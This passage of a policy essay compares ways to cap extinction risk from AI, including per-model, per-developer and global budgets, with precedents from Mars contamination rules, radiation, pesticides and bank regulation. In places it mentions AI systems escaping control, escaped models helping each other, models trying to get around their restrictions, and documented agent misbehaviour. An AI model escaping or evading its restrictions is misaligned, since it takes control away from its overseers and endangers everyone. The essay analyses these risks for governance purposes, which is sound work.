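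Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has targets for the risk to a person living outside a site from accidents anywhere on the site, and separate targets for accidents at a single facility. People who borrow the numbers can easily miss this distinction. For example, Ziosi and colleagues give the British limits on the risk of death as one in 10,000 and one in a million "per plant-year", but for people living outside the site the regulator applies those figures to the whole site.

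### A budget for each developer

If the limit applies to a developer's total risk, the developer gains nothing by splitting a release, because both halves count against the same limit. The table shows four ways to apply a limit of one in 10,000 to the reference case.

| One in 10,000 for each | Allowances over 70 years | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of models | 140 | 1.4% |
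| Developer, per year | 350 | 3.4% |
| Model | 1,400 | 13% |
| Model, with every release split in two | 2,800 | 24% |

The total risk now depends on the number of developers, so a sixth company would raise it by a fifth. There could easily be more than six. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and 20 had promised to. If each of the twelve reached Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, the world's total would be about one in eight million per year. With 20 companies, it would be one in five million.

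Under a limit per developer, a merger halves two developers' joint allowance. If they keep all their models, each must on average become half as risky. A company that splits in two gets a second allowance, which gives developers a reason to move their riskiest projects into subsidiaries. A regulator would therefore have to count companies under common control as one. SB 53 already does something similar by including affiliates' revenue when it measures a company's size. A limit per developer also conflicts with competition policy, which usually welcomes new companies.

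Campos and colleagues describe how a developer could manage such an allowance by treating its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a budget to spend on capabilities. A company that wants to sell a better programming agent might spend a large part of its budget on coding ability, which brings a risk of cyberattacks, and leave less for biology skills. It should base the division on expert advice about the risks and benefits of each capability.

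The developer then has to turn each share of the budget into something it can measure. It chooses a test of the dangerous ability and a score on that test that will trigger precautions. It uses a model of how harm could occur to work out how strong those precautions must be. Campos and colleagues give an invented example in which a score of 60% on a hacking test requires a certain level of computer security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Any two of the budget, the test score and the precautions determine the third. There are few known precautions against the worst risks, so a developer that reaches its limit will usually have to hold back the capability. If it can't achieve the required precautions, it must stop development until it can.

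Suppose a developer has a yearly extinction risk budget of ten in a billion, and one model that can do AI research uses six of it. A second model like it would bring the total to twelve and exceed the budget. Under a limit of ten in a billion per model, both would pass. The budget works only if the developer adds up the risks from all its models. Campos and colleagues also recommend a register that records, for each type of risk, the level posed by the developer's riskiest model. That register would show six in a billion whether the developer ran one such model or four.

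The proposal also leaves some doubt about whether the risk budget belongs to society as a whole or to each developer. Regulators would set one tolerance for all AI systems together, but developers would set their own until regulators act, and the proposal's explanation describes a budget that developers use up. Five developers could then each take on as much risk as society tolerates from all AI systems combined.

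One example is a limit of a "10% chance per year that an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) If the limit covers all LLMs together, the yearly risk is at most 10%. If it applies separately to each of the 20 models in the reference case, the yearly chance that at least one enables such damage is as high as 88%, assuming the models are independent.

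### Marginal risk

A developer that can't show that its risk is below a fixed limit may argue instead that its marginal risk, the amount it adds to existing risk, is small. Williams and colleagues regard this approach as generally sensible because added risk is often easier to measure than total risk. But the result depends on the baseline, which could be what people can do without AI, the models of 2023, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model.

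The competitor's model is the most contentious baseline. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to it in their safety policies, some only by implication. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

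Under Meta's policy, a model belonged in the most serious category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model. Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack. Taken literally, the policy oddly excludes both models from that category, because neither uniquely enables the attack. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

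The case for comparing with competitors is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get a recipe from one company's model, a second company gains little by refusing to give it. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. They also doubt that companies can judge competitors' safeguards well, since some safeguards are secret and companies struggle to evaluate even their own.

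The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model can escape whether or not the first one does. If each has a 1% chance of escaping and the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Two escaped models might also help each other.

Comparisons with competitors mislead most when the total risk is high. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that only the first such AI matters and has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of extinction is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. These additions total less than nine points, which leaves about 80 points that no developer takes responsibility for. This problem goes away at very small risks, because the separate additions then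 add up to almost exactly the total.

Being one of several developers is a poor defence. If ten developers are equally risky, each is responsible for a tenth of the total risk. Russell thinks current systems are at least 100,000 times too dangerous, so each developer's share would still be at least 10,000 times too high.

The baseline can also rise if a rule lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model already in service. In the reference case, if 20 releases in a row each used the full 10%, the last would be 6.7 times as risky as the model they started from. After two years the factor would be 45. Lowering the limit to 5% wouldn't help if developers released twice as often, since 40 increases of 5% multiply the risk by seven. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" effect. They also fear a sudden version, in which one careless company gives all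 the others an excuse to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to have stronger safeguards than the competitor would slow such a race, but a company can keep that promise with safeguards only slightly stronger than the worst company's.

Other industries also compare products, but generally to tighten safety requirements rather than relax them. A principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. An airline couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Critics of marginal risk make a similar point about laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless.

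Defenders reply that some developers build AI because they expect to lower the total risk, for instance by staying ahead of less careful companies. If they are right, their marginal risk is negative, and a fixed limit per developer could force out a company that was making everyone safer. This is possible, but every developer has an interest in believing it about itself, and at most a few can be right.

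The same argument applies to whether a company should ever pause. Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition depends on how far along competitors are, whereas the older clause about competitors depended on how careful they were. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the rest, so if all five developers in the reference case adopted the condition, at least four would be free to continue at any moment, and in a close race all five would be.

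Anthropic's position is defensible, since a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. But the risk Anthropic allows itself then depends on where it stands relative to its competitors, and the total risk from all companies has no limit.

### What current laws and company policies count

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models could do harm on a very large scale, and it applies those duties model by model. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code, as METR quotes it, requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The tiers may include estimates of risk, but the code doesn't require them or set an acceptable probability. Williams and colleagues found it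 unclear whether the code lets developers use competitors' models as a baseline when they judge safety.

SB 53 mixes the two units. A developer has to write, publish and follow a single safety policy for all its most advanced models, but the thresholds in that policy are supposed to show whether "a frontier model" has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could have ten models just below a threshold, and the threshold wouldn't require it to add up their risks. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for one. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers and doesn't set an acceptable probability either.

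Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, so the content of that policy matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores reflect what the companies promised on paper, which may differ from what they do. The paper and the framework by Campos and colleagues that supplied its criteria were both written at SaferAI, so a company with a different approach to safety might object to the marks.

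Regardless of the marking scheme, none of the twelve policies stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and, on this finding, didn't give an acceptable chance either. No company described how it had decided what level of risk was tolerable.

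Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company can test for such a capability before release, but it can't test for a probability of extinction. Ziosi and colleagues point out, however, that capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on circumstances outside the model. A model's result against a capability threshold is the same whether the company runs one such model or 20.

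The policies covered loss of control in even less detail. xAI's policy included the risk but did not specify a tolerable level. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for AI that works against its developers' intentions as exploratory, and expressly declined to attach any standard of acceptable risk to them. Cohere left out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, saying that research into how likely this was to cause real harm was still immature.

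## One global budget or a separate allowance for each system

None of the laws or company policies described above limits the total risk from all AI. A regulator could limit it by setting a global budget, a total probability that all AI systems together may not exceed, and giving each developer or model a share. The alternative is a separate allowance, which each developer or model may use in full whatever the others do. If Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year were a global budget split equally, each of the five developers in the reference case would get one in 500 million per year, and each of the 20 models one in 2 billion.

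### The case for a global budget

The argument has four steps:

1. Every AI system that could cause extinction puts everyone on Earth at risk.
2. Extinction can happen only once, and it is equally bad whichever system causes it.
3. What matters to each person is therefore the total probability of extinction from all systems, not how that total is divided.
4. So if there is a highest tolerable risk, it is a limit on the total, and limits for single systems are acceptable only if they keep the total within it.

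The first step is false for most other hazards. A chemical plant in Belgium poses no risk to someone in Brazil, so Belgian regulators can set a limit for the plant without considering how many plants there are worldwide. Because of the second step, nobody can wait for an accident and then lower the total.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because the tolerable total risk may depend on the benefits, and 20 models may bring more benefits than five. That would be a reason to choose a larger total for 20 models after looking at what the extra 15 would do. Separate allowances instead raise the total with each new model, even if the twentieth does the same job as the nineteenth.

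### The case for separate allowances

The main objection to a global budget is that nobody can enforce it. No world regulator exists, and the governments that host AI developers would have to agree on a total and on how to divide it. Any one of them can adopt a separate allowance without the others' agreement. This is an advantage, but it concerns who enforces the limit, not how high it should be. A government acting alone can still start from a world total. If two of the five developers are in its territory, it can hold each to two in a billion and leave the remaining six in a billion for other countries. It can't make those countries comply, but the same is true of a separate allowance.

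A second objection is that a company applying for a licence, like an aircraft manufacturer, can answer only for its own product. That is true, but a global budget doesn't require more. Under fishing quotas, for example, a government decides how many tonnes of cod all boats may catch in total each year, and each boat's owner is responsible only for that boat's share. An AI regulator would have to keep track of the total and change the shares if the number of developers changed.

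Supporters of separate allowances also worry about latecomers. If five developers hold the whole budget, a sixth can't enter the market, however safe its models are. The regulator could make room by reserving part of the budget for newcomers or letting all shares expire each year. The regulator should also let a safer model take over the share of the one it replaces, to avoid repeating the mistake that two members of the NRC's advisory committee warned about with old reactors. Some conflict with newcomers is still unavoidable. A separate allowance would let the sixth developer in, but would add to the risk everyone else faces.

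### Mars

The closest precedent for a global budget is the effort to keep Earth's microbes off Mars. At the start of the space age, biologists feared that spacecraft would carry bacteria there, which would multiply before anyone could find out whether Mars had its own life. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) recounts how the biologist Joshua Lederberg saw that one careless nation could ruin the search for all the others. Contamination was also irreversible, so a second failure would add little harm.

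The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, responded by capping the total. In 1969 it decided that the probability of contaminating Mars should be no more than one in 1,000 during the whole "period of biological exploration", according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). The period was to end in 1988. Each spacefaring nation received a share of the one in 1,000 and divided that share among its missions (Tennen, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, 2002).

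An earlier rule, from 1964, set its limit per spacecraft. Any craft bound for the surface or atmosphere could have at most a one in 10,000 chance of carrying even one live organism. Tennen treats the later figure of one in 1,000 as a tenfold change in the same limit, although it covered all missions together. One forecast of the time expected 60 landers. If each had exactly met the 1964 rule, the chance that at least one carried a live organism would have been about 0.6%, six times the later cap. The later rule therefore wasn't simply ten times laxer, though the comparison doesn't show which rule was stricter, because such an organism would still have had to survive the flight and grow.

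Engineers carried the division further, down to parts of a spacecraft. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, described how this would work for a Mars mission planned for 1973, which never flew. (The Voyager probes that later visited the outer planets were a separate project.) The probabilities of contamination by all the possible routes had to add up to no more than the mission's limit. (Simple addition is accurate for probabilities this small.)

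Planners first split the limit between the launch rocket and the mission's two spacecraft, then split each share again. The routes at the bottom of the diagram included exhaust from the steering jets and fragments of a spacecraft hit by a meteorite. Each route had one space for its allocated probability and another for the engineers' estimate.

The diagram also had spaces for "other modes", meaning routes that nobody had identified. Chamberlain conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important route might be larger than the tiny probability set aside for these modes. He also thought that the tests needed to confirm such small probabilities would be hopelessly long and costly. The exercise couldn't prove that engineers had met the limit, but he considered it worthwhile because it made them look for every route and deal with the worst ones.

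COSPAR gave up the cap in 1984, mainly because nobody could calculate the risk. The calculation multiplied the number of microbes aboard by the fraction left after sterilisation, and then by the chances that a microbe would survive the flight, reach the surface, get out of the spacecraft and grow. Engineers could estimate most of these factors. But according to the National Research Council, estimates of the chance of growth varied by a factor of up to ten billion between 1964 and 1978, so the calculated risk of the same landing could vary just as much. In 1978 a committee "reluctantly" recommended values for the chance of growth because the policy required a number.

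Since then, COSPAR has set requirements by mission type and destination. By 2006, a Mars lander that wasn't looking for life could carry about 300,000 bacterial spores, while one that was had to meet the standard of the sterilised Viking landers of the 1970s, equivalent to about 30 spores on its surface. These are separate allowances, since each new lander gets the full number. Their great advantage is that technicians can count spores, although the standard test misses many other microbes. A limit on spores still allows some total probability of contaminating Mars, but the rule no longer states that probability, which depends on the chance of growth and the number of landers sent.

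The Mars budget shows that rival governments' scientists could agree on a total and how to divide it, even during the Cold War. It is weaker evidence that such a budget can be enforced. COSPAR's requirements were scientific self-regulation without the force of law, as Tennen points out, and breaking them would have done great harm to science but killed no one. Estimates of AI extinction risk are about as uncertain as estimates of the chance that microbes would grow on Mars were, so a regulator might likewise have to base its rules on things testers can count, such as how often a model tries to get around its restrictions. It could still use a total to decide how strict those rules should be.

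### Radiation and pesticides

Radiation protection sets a total limit for each person and a lower limit for each source. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a member of the public receive a dose of no more than one millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. This excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation, which gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. The limit for each source, called a dose constraint, is lower because someone could live near several sources. Britain sets it at 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new source and 0.5 for a whole site. A person exposed to three new sources, each at its constraint, would receive 0.9 millisieverts a year, which is still under the total limit.

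British regulators set the allowance for each source at 0.3 millisieverts without dividing the one-millisievert total by the number of sources in the country. They could do this because radiation falls off with distance and few people receive a large dose from more than two or three sources. With extinction risk, everyone is exposed to every source, so 20 models that each used 30% of the tolerable total would together reach six times that total.

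In the US, the NRC's rule also sets a limit of one millisievert a year, but applies it to the dose from each licensed operation. Two neighbouring licensees could, on paper, give the same person two millisieverts. This seldom matters in practice, again because of distance, but the same number is a total in one regulatory system and a separate allowance in another.

American pesticide law comes closer to a shared budget. Since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the EPA has had to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home. It calls the largest safe total the "risk cup". Each approved use adds to the total, and once the total reaches the limit, the EPA can't approve another use until the manufacturer gives one up. The law also requires the EPA to consider together pesticides that poison the body in the same way, even if different companies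 make them.

In 2000, manufacturers of the insecticide chlorpyrifos agreed to end nearly all its uses in homes and to stop its use on tomatoes, but kept most of the uses on farms. The regulator set the total allowed exposure, and the companies had a large say in which uses to give up. This worked because chemists can measure how much of a pesticide is on an apple. The total was also a dose below which toxicologists expect no harm, not a probability of harm. An AI regulator would have no residue to measure and no safe dose.

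### From a national limit to a limit for each site

A Dutch method shows how to calculate a share from a total. In *A framework for risk evaluation* (1995), the engineer Han Vrijling and his co-authors began with the number of deaths that the whole country might tolerate from one kind of activity in a year. Their condition was:

E + kσ < 100β

E is the expected number of deaths, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies from year to year. The factor k, set at 3, gives extra weight to rare accidents with many victims. The factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and ranges from 0.01 for risks imposed on people to 100 for risks such as mountaineering.

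Suppose that n independent sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. For rare accidents σ is about N√(np), which is much larger than E. Leaving out E and solving for p gives the limit for each site:

p < (100β / kN)² / n

With β at 0.03 and 1,000 sites, the probability of an accident that kills ten people must be at most one in 100,000 per year at each site. The Dutch government set the same limit for chemical plants at the time, though its rule didn't depend on the number of plants. For 100 deaths, the limit is one in ten million. Doubling the number of sites halves the limit for each.

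This avoids much of the enforcement problem. A local inspector needs to know only the site's limit, while a national official has to count the sites. But the limit is out of date as soon as the number of sites changes. The Netherlands builds chemical plants slowly enough that the government could recalculate every few years. In the reference case, every model is replaced yearly, so a regulator would have to recalculate much more often or fix the number of models in advance.

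US government guidelines limit the risk from each satellite, regardless of how many an operator has. Debris from a satellite falling back to Earth should have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring or killing anyone. The total risk was modest when an operator had a handful of satellites, but companies have since launched constellations of thousands. If a constellation has 10,000 satellites and replaces each after five years, 2,000 fall to Earth every year. If each just met the guideline, their debris would injure or kill about one person every five years.

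In 2023 the FAA told Congress that by 2035 debris from large constellations could injure or kill someone every two years. SpaceX, which runs the largest constellation, objected that the FAA had counted debris that would never reach the ground, because its satellites burn up completely. If SpaceX is right, the total risk is low because of how the company designs its satellites. The limit per satellite would have allowed a much higher total.

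### Ways to divide a budget

Suppose the world's governments adopted Russell's figure as a global budget of ten in a billion per year, and the five developers' systems had posed risks of four, two, two, one and one in a billion the year before. Those risks would already add up to the whole budget when a sixth developer asked for a share.

| Rule | Shares in a billion | What the sixth developer gets |
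|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.67 each, down from 2 | A full share at once |
| Past use | 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 | Nothing, unless it can buy a share |
| Benefit | Whatever the regulator decides | A share if it can show enough benefit |
| Auction | Whatever each developer buys | A share if it can pay |

Equal shares favor newcomers the most, but each new entrant forces the others to cut their risk or withdraw a model they have already released. Someone must also decide who receives the equal shares. If each developer gets one, a company can increase its combined share by splitting up. An equal share for each person in the world would give the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, only about 4% of the total.

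Dividing by past use causes the least disruption at first, which is why governments have often chosen it. When Iceland introduced cod quotas in 1984, it based each boat's share on its catch in the previous three years. For AI, this would give the largest share to the developer that had taken the largest risks. Developers who expected such a rule would also have a reason to take more risk before it started. The European Union's carbon market, which gave industrial plants many free permits, kept a reserve for newcomers. An AI regulator could do the same, but the reserve would have to come out of other developers' shares.

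Dividing the budget according to benefit fits the reason for accepting any risk at all. It would favour a model that might help cure a disease over a slightly better chatbot. But somebody would have to compare such benefits before they had materialised, and the companies claiming them would know much more than the regulator. Established companies could also afford more lobbyists to argue for a larger share.

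An auction avoids these comparisons and rewards safety. Suppose two developers each expect a profit of $6 billion from a model, but one model needs six units of the budget and the other only two. The first developer can pay up to $1 billion a unit and the second up to $3 billion, so the safer developer can outbid the other. However, companies bid based on their expected profit, which may differ greatly from the public benefit, and a small company with a safe model may not have the money.

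All these rules except equal shares depend on knowing how much risk or benefit each system brings, and even equal shares are useless unless someone can check that a developer has stayed within its own. An auction makes errors in the estimates especially dangerous, because among developers with equally risky models, the one that underestimates its risk the most will tend to win. For example, a developer that wrongly believes its model needs two units instead of six will outbid one that correctly estimates it needs six. Carbon markets have less of this problem because a power station's emissions can be calculated from the fuel it burns.

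### When one actor stays outside

The Soviet Union gave little information about how it was using its share of the Mars budget. Its space programme kept its sterilisation methods largely secret. In 1959 it crashed a probe, Luna II, into the Moon and claimed to have decontaminated it first, but Western scientists couldn't check. According to NASA, they sometimes had to rely on personal contacts, gossip and translated newspapers.

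Some American scientists concluded that their own country's rules were too strict. *Planetary Contamination II*, an article published in 1967, argued that no American restraint could bring the chance of contaminating Mars or Venus below the level that Soviet missions had already created. It proposed that COSPAR estimate the Soviet contribution and allow the American one to be a fixed fraction of it. If the Soviets wouldn't provide enough information, the article said, the United States should give its engineers more freedom, including the use of sterilisation methods that didn't rely on heat.

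The premise is correct, and for Mars the conclusion is reasonable. If Soviet missions carried a 1% chance of contamination and American missions added 0.1%, removing the American part would be expensive and leave the total nearly unchanged. But whether an added 0.1% is small enough to ignore depends on the harm. If it were a chance of human extinction, it would mean eight million expected deaths. Tying one country's limit to another's also allows the more careful country to double its risk if the less careful one does.

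Suppose one of the five AI developers refuses to join the shared budget of ten in a billion. If its systems pose a risk of four in a billion, the other four can keep the total within the budget by sharing the remaining six. But then the careful developers have to make up for the careless one, which gives each of them a reason to leave. If the outsider's risk is one in a million, it is 100 times the whole budget, and the total would exceed the budget even if the other four shut down.

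They could then stop anyway, keep the shares they would have had if everyone had joined, or abandon the limits. Keeping those shares is the most defensible choice because it limits the risk they add to eight in a billion, less than a hundredth of the outsider's, and doesn't reward anyone for leaving. The total remains far too high, but only action against the outsider, such as cutting off its supply of advanced chips, can change that. A global budget would still be useful for showing how much of the excess comes from the outsider. Separate allowances would show that four developers complied and one didn't, but not how large the problem was.

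### Risk contracts

The idea of trading parts of a risk budget like carbon permits comes from a 2016 online proposal. Each person then alive would start with a budget of 10^-15, or one in a quadrillion. Anyone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment would first have to buy enough of the budget from others. With about 7.4 billion people, the total comes to about 7 × 10^-6, or one in 135,000.

The proposal gives no period for this total. People don't get a new budget by surviving a risk, so if nobody receives a new one, the limit for all time is one in 135,000, roughly what Russell's limit would permit in 740 years. If every newborn also received 10^-15, about 130 million births a year would add 1.3 × 10^-7 to the total annually, 13 times Russell's yearly limit.

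A developer whose model carried a one-in-a-million risk would need to buy the budgets of a billion people, and might get them very cheaply. Someone who sells a budget of 10^-15 adds that much to her own chance of dying. At the $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life, the added risk is worth about a millionth of a cent to her. Nearly all of the harm falls on other people, so the price would be a poor measure of how bad the risk is. It would reflect only how scarce the permits were, and all of the protection would come from the fixed total.

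To guard against dishonest buyers, the contracts require a seller to deduct from her budget the chance that the buyer will break the terms. If her budget is too small to cover that chance, she can't sell. Taken literally, this rule could stop almost all trade. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a buyer would ignore its limit and kill everyone, covering that chance alone would take a billion people's budgets.

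The proposer was thinking especially of AI systems that build other AI systems. Each system would have to pass on part of its budget to the ones it creates. Suppose every system builds one successor and gives it half its budget, and each unit of safety work halves the successor's risk. The first successor then needs one unit of work, the second needs two and the tenth needs ten, for a total of 55. After 100 generations the total would be 5,050. That increase is manageable, but only if another unit of work always halves the risk. If the safety methods share a flaw, repeating them reduces the risk much less.

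Critics of the proposal mostly doubted that anyone could measure such small probabilities. The proposer answered that upper bounds would be enough, as when rocket engineers calculate how many spare components a critical system needs. One critic replied by citing Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed in 1998 although its models had rated its risks as low. Limits on calculated risk can even encourage people to take more of the risks their model leaves out. This is a strong objection to trading, because a buyer profits from every risk its estimate misses, but a weaker one to a global budget, since separate allowances need estimates too.

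Critics also asked where the 10^-15 came from. The proposer said the number was arbitrary, but that some budget was needed because people acting separately might each accept a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world for a large enough personal gain. That is a good argument for a shared limit, but not for this particular number.

### Buffers modelled on bank regulation

A more recent paper, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), borrows from the banking rules that governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, regulators had mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. The international Basel III rules made banks hold more capital to absorb losses, and let regulators raise the requirement for all banks when lending across the economy grew too fast. The paper proposes similar rules for the AI systems that developers use internally, which limits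 based on deployment hours can miss.

Each model would receive a score for how much damage it could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are numbers between zero and one that compare the model with the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. Mehta adds measures of how many hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Models with high damage scores, little testing or erratic behaviour would need larger "buffers", such as stricter isolation from networks, slower release and more independent audits.

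The part that resembles a global budget is an index of how fast the largest developers' combined scores are growing. If it rises quickly, a government coordinator can tighten the requirements for all of them. A developer could then face stricter rules because of what its competitors did, which never happens under separate allowances.

But the index measures speed, and the scheme doesn't start from a tolerable total. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction rose to one in 1,000 and stayed there. The index would stop rising, and the coordinator could relax the extra requirements even though the risk was 100,000 times Russell's limit. Mehta defends relaxing them in calm periods, partly because rules that only get stricter are less likely to survive changes of government. That may be true, but then some other rule has to limit the level of risk.

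The comparison with the rest of the industry causes a similar problem. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, every older model's autonomy score halves, though the older models are as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate for comparing developers at a given time, but it makes the scores unsuitable for checking whether the total stays below a fixed limit.

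Mehta acknowledges two limits to the comparison with banks. Nobody can audit AI risk the way accountants audit a bank's capital, and no central bank could step in after a dangerous system had spread. The plan would begin as a voluntary trial and assumes that the major developers comply, so it leaves outsiders to other measures, such as export controls.

Regulators could also divide a budget within a single AI system. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) split a system's risk, measured as expected harm, into parts due to its data, its hardware and its model, with a limit for each. They acknowledge that the parts can interact, so the division is a practical convention rather than a claim about separate causes. Like the division of the Mars mission, it helps engineers find which part needs work, but it doesn't determine how large the system's own share should be.

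### A single developer

The budget would not need to be divided if there were only one developer. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a set of proposals addressed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, calls for an international consortium to run the world's only project to build AI with general abilities at or above human level. Nobody else could train a model using more than a fixed amount of computing power, which Miotti recommends setting at about the level of ChatGPT. The consortium's risk would then be close to the world's total, and it would have no competitors to pressure it to hurry.

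If one organisation did all the development, its managers would still have to divide the global budget among their models and over the years. They would also answer to governments with different views of the benefits, so the argument over shares could continue inside the organisation. Any mistake in its safety methods would be more serious, because no independent developer would be using different methods.

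The consortium's share would not be quite the whole budget, because Miotti would also let companies train models below the cap. To train a model above a lower "danger threshold", a company would first have to show that the risk of extinction stayed below an acceptable level. If each company could use the full acceptable level, the total risk would again depend on the number of companies.

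## When the risks of many systems do not simply add up

Multiplying a target by the number of systems gives the total risk only if the systems fail independently and each risk is small. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Developers build their models in similar ways, so one flaw could affect many of them. Some people also estimate that the risk from a single developer is far too large for simple addition to work. A new system can also make the others more or less dangerous.

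### The highest and lowest possible total

Suppose 20 models each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction in a given year. Even if nobody knows how their failures are related, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction lies between two limits:

largest single risk ≤ total risk ≤ sum of all the risks

The total can't be below one in a million, because each model alone poses that much risk. It is exactly one in a million if all 20 models would fail in the same circumstances and no others. It reaches the upper limit, 20 in a million, if no two models would fail in the same circumstances. If the models fail independently, the total is about a thousandth of a percent below the upper limit.

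*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for analysts who lack information about how uncertain quantities depend on each other. For a limit on extinction risk, the cautious choice is to add up the risks of the individual systems. A regulator who divides a budget of ten in a billion equally among 20 models allows each a risk of 0.5 in a billion, and the total stays within the budget however the models' failures are related. If all the models fail together, the true total is 0.5 in a billion, so the limit on each model was 20 times stricter than necessary.

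The upper limit applies only to the risks the models pose when all of them are in use. If testers examine each model alone, and the models make one another more dangerous, the total risk can be higher than the sum of the test results.

### The common-cause model

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together for one shared reason. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes a simple way to account for such failures, called the beta-factor model. In this model, a share β of each component's probability of failure comes from causes that make every component in the group fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that component. The model leaves out causes in between, such as one that disables three components out of five.

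For n AI models that each have a small probability p of causing extinction, the total is about:

P ≈ p[β + (1 − β)n]

The total risk is the common part plus n times the separate part. If p is one in a million, β is one half and n is 20 models, the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 in a million.

| Share of each model's risk common to all (β) | Total for 20 models, in a million | Added by a 21st model, in a million |
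|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The number of models matters unless nearly all of the risk is common to them. Even if 95% of the risk is common, the total is about twice the risk from one model.

A new common cause usually raises both β and the total risk, so a high β doesn't mean that the total is low. Suppose the 20 models fail independently at first, and then all their developers adopt the same software tool. A flaw in the tool has a ten-in-a-million chance of making every model cause extinction. β rises from zero to 91%, and the total rises from 20 to 30 in a million.

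Real AI models would also fall into groups by developer, since one developer's four models presumably have more in common with each other than with a competitor's. If 20% of each model's risk is shared across the whole industry, 50% is shared among its developer's models and 30% is its own, the total for the five developers of the reference case is 0.2 + (5 × 0.5) + (20 × 0.3) = 8.7 in a million.

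Nobody knows the real percentages. For reactors, the NRC generally uses a more detailed method, with separate figures for the share of failures that involve exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. It can do this because plants have kept records of pumps and generators failing together. The NRC considers the beta-factor model useful where such data are scarce, and there will never be any for extinction.

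Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that simpler risk models often treat factors as independent when they aren't, and that Bayesian networks can represent the connections between them. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and they report that well-calibrated ones are hard to get from experts.

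### What AI developers have in common

Nuclear analysts look for components that share a design, manufacturer, maintenance, operating conditions or surroundings. Buying from two manufacturers doesn't guarantee that components will fail independently. According to the NRC, the packing that seals the pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps in 1998, so the two types shared a weak point despite their different drives.

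Leading AI developers also have much in common. They train the same basic type of neural network on much of the same internet text, read each other's papers and hire each other's researchers, and many of them buy chips from Nvidia. If the usual training methods tend to produce models that pursue the wrong goals, several companies could end up with dangerous models at about the same time. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents across all the major AI companies, which is some evidence of shared weaknesses. However, these incidents were far less serious than extinction, and similar behaviour can have different causes.

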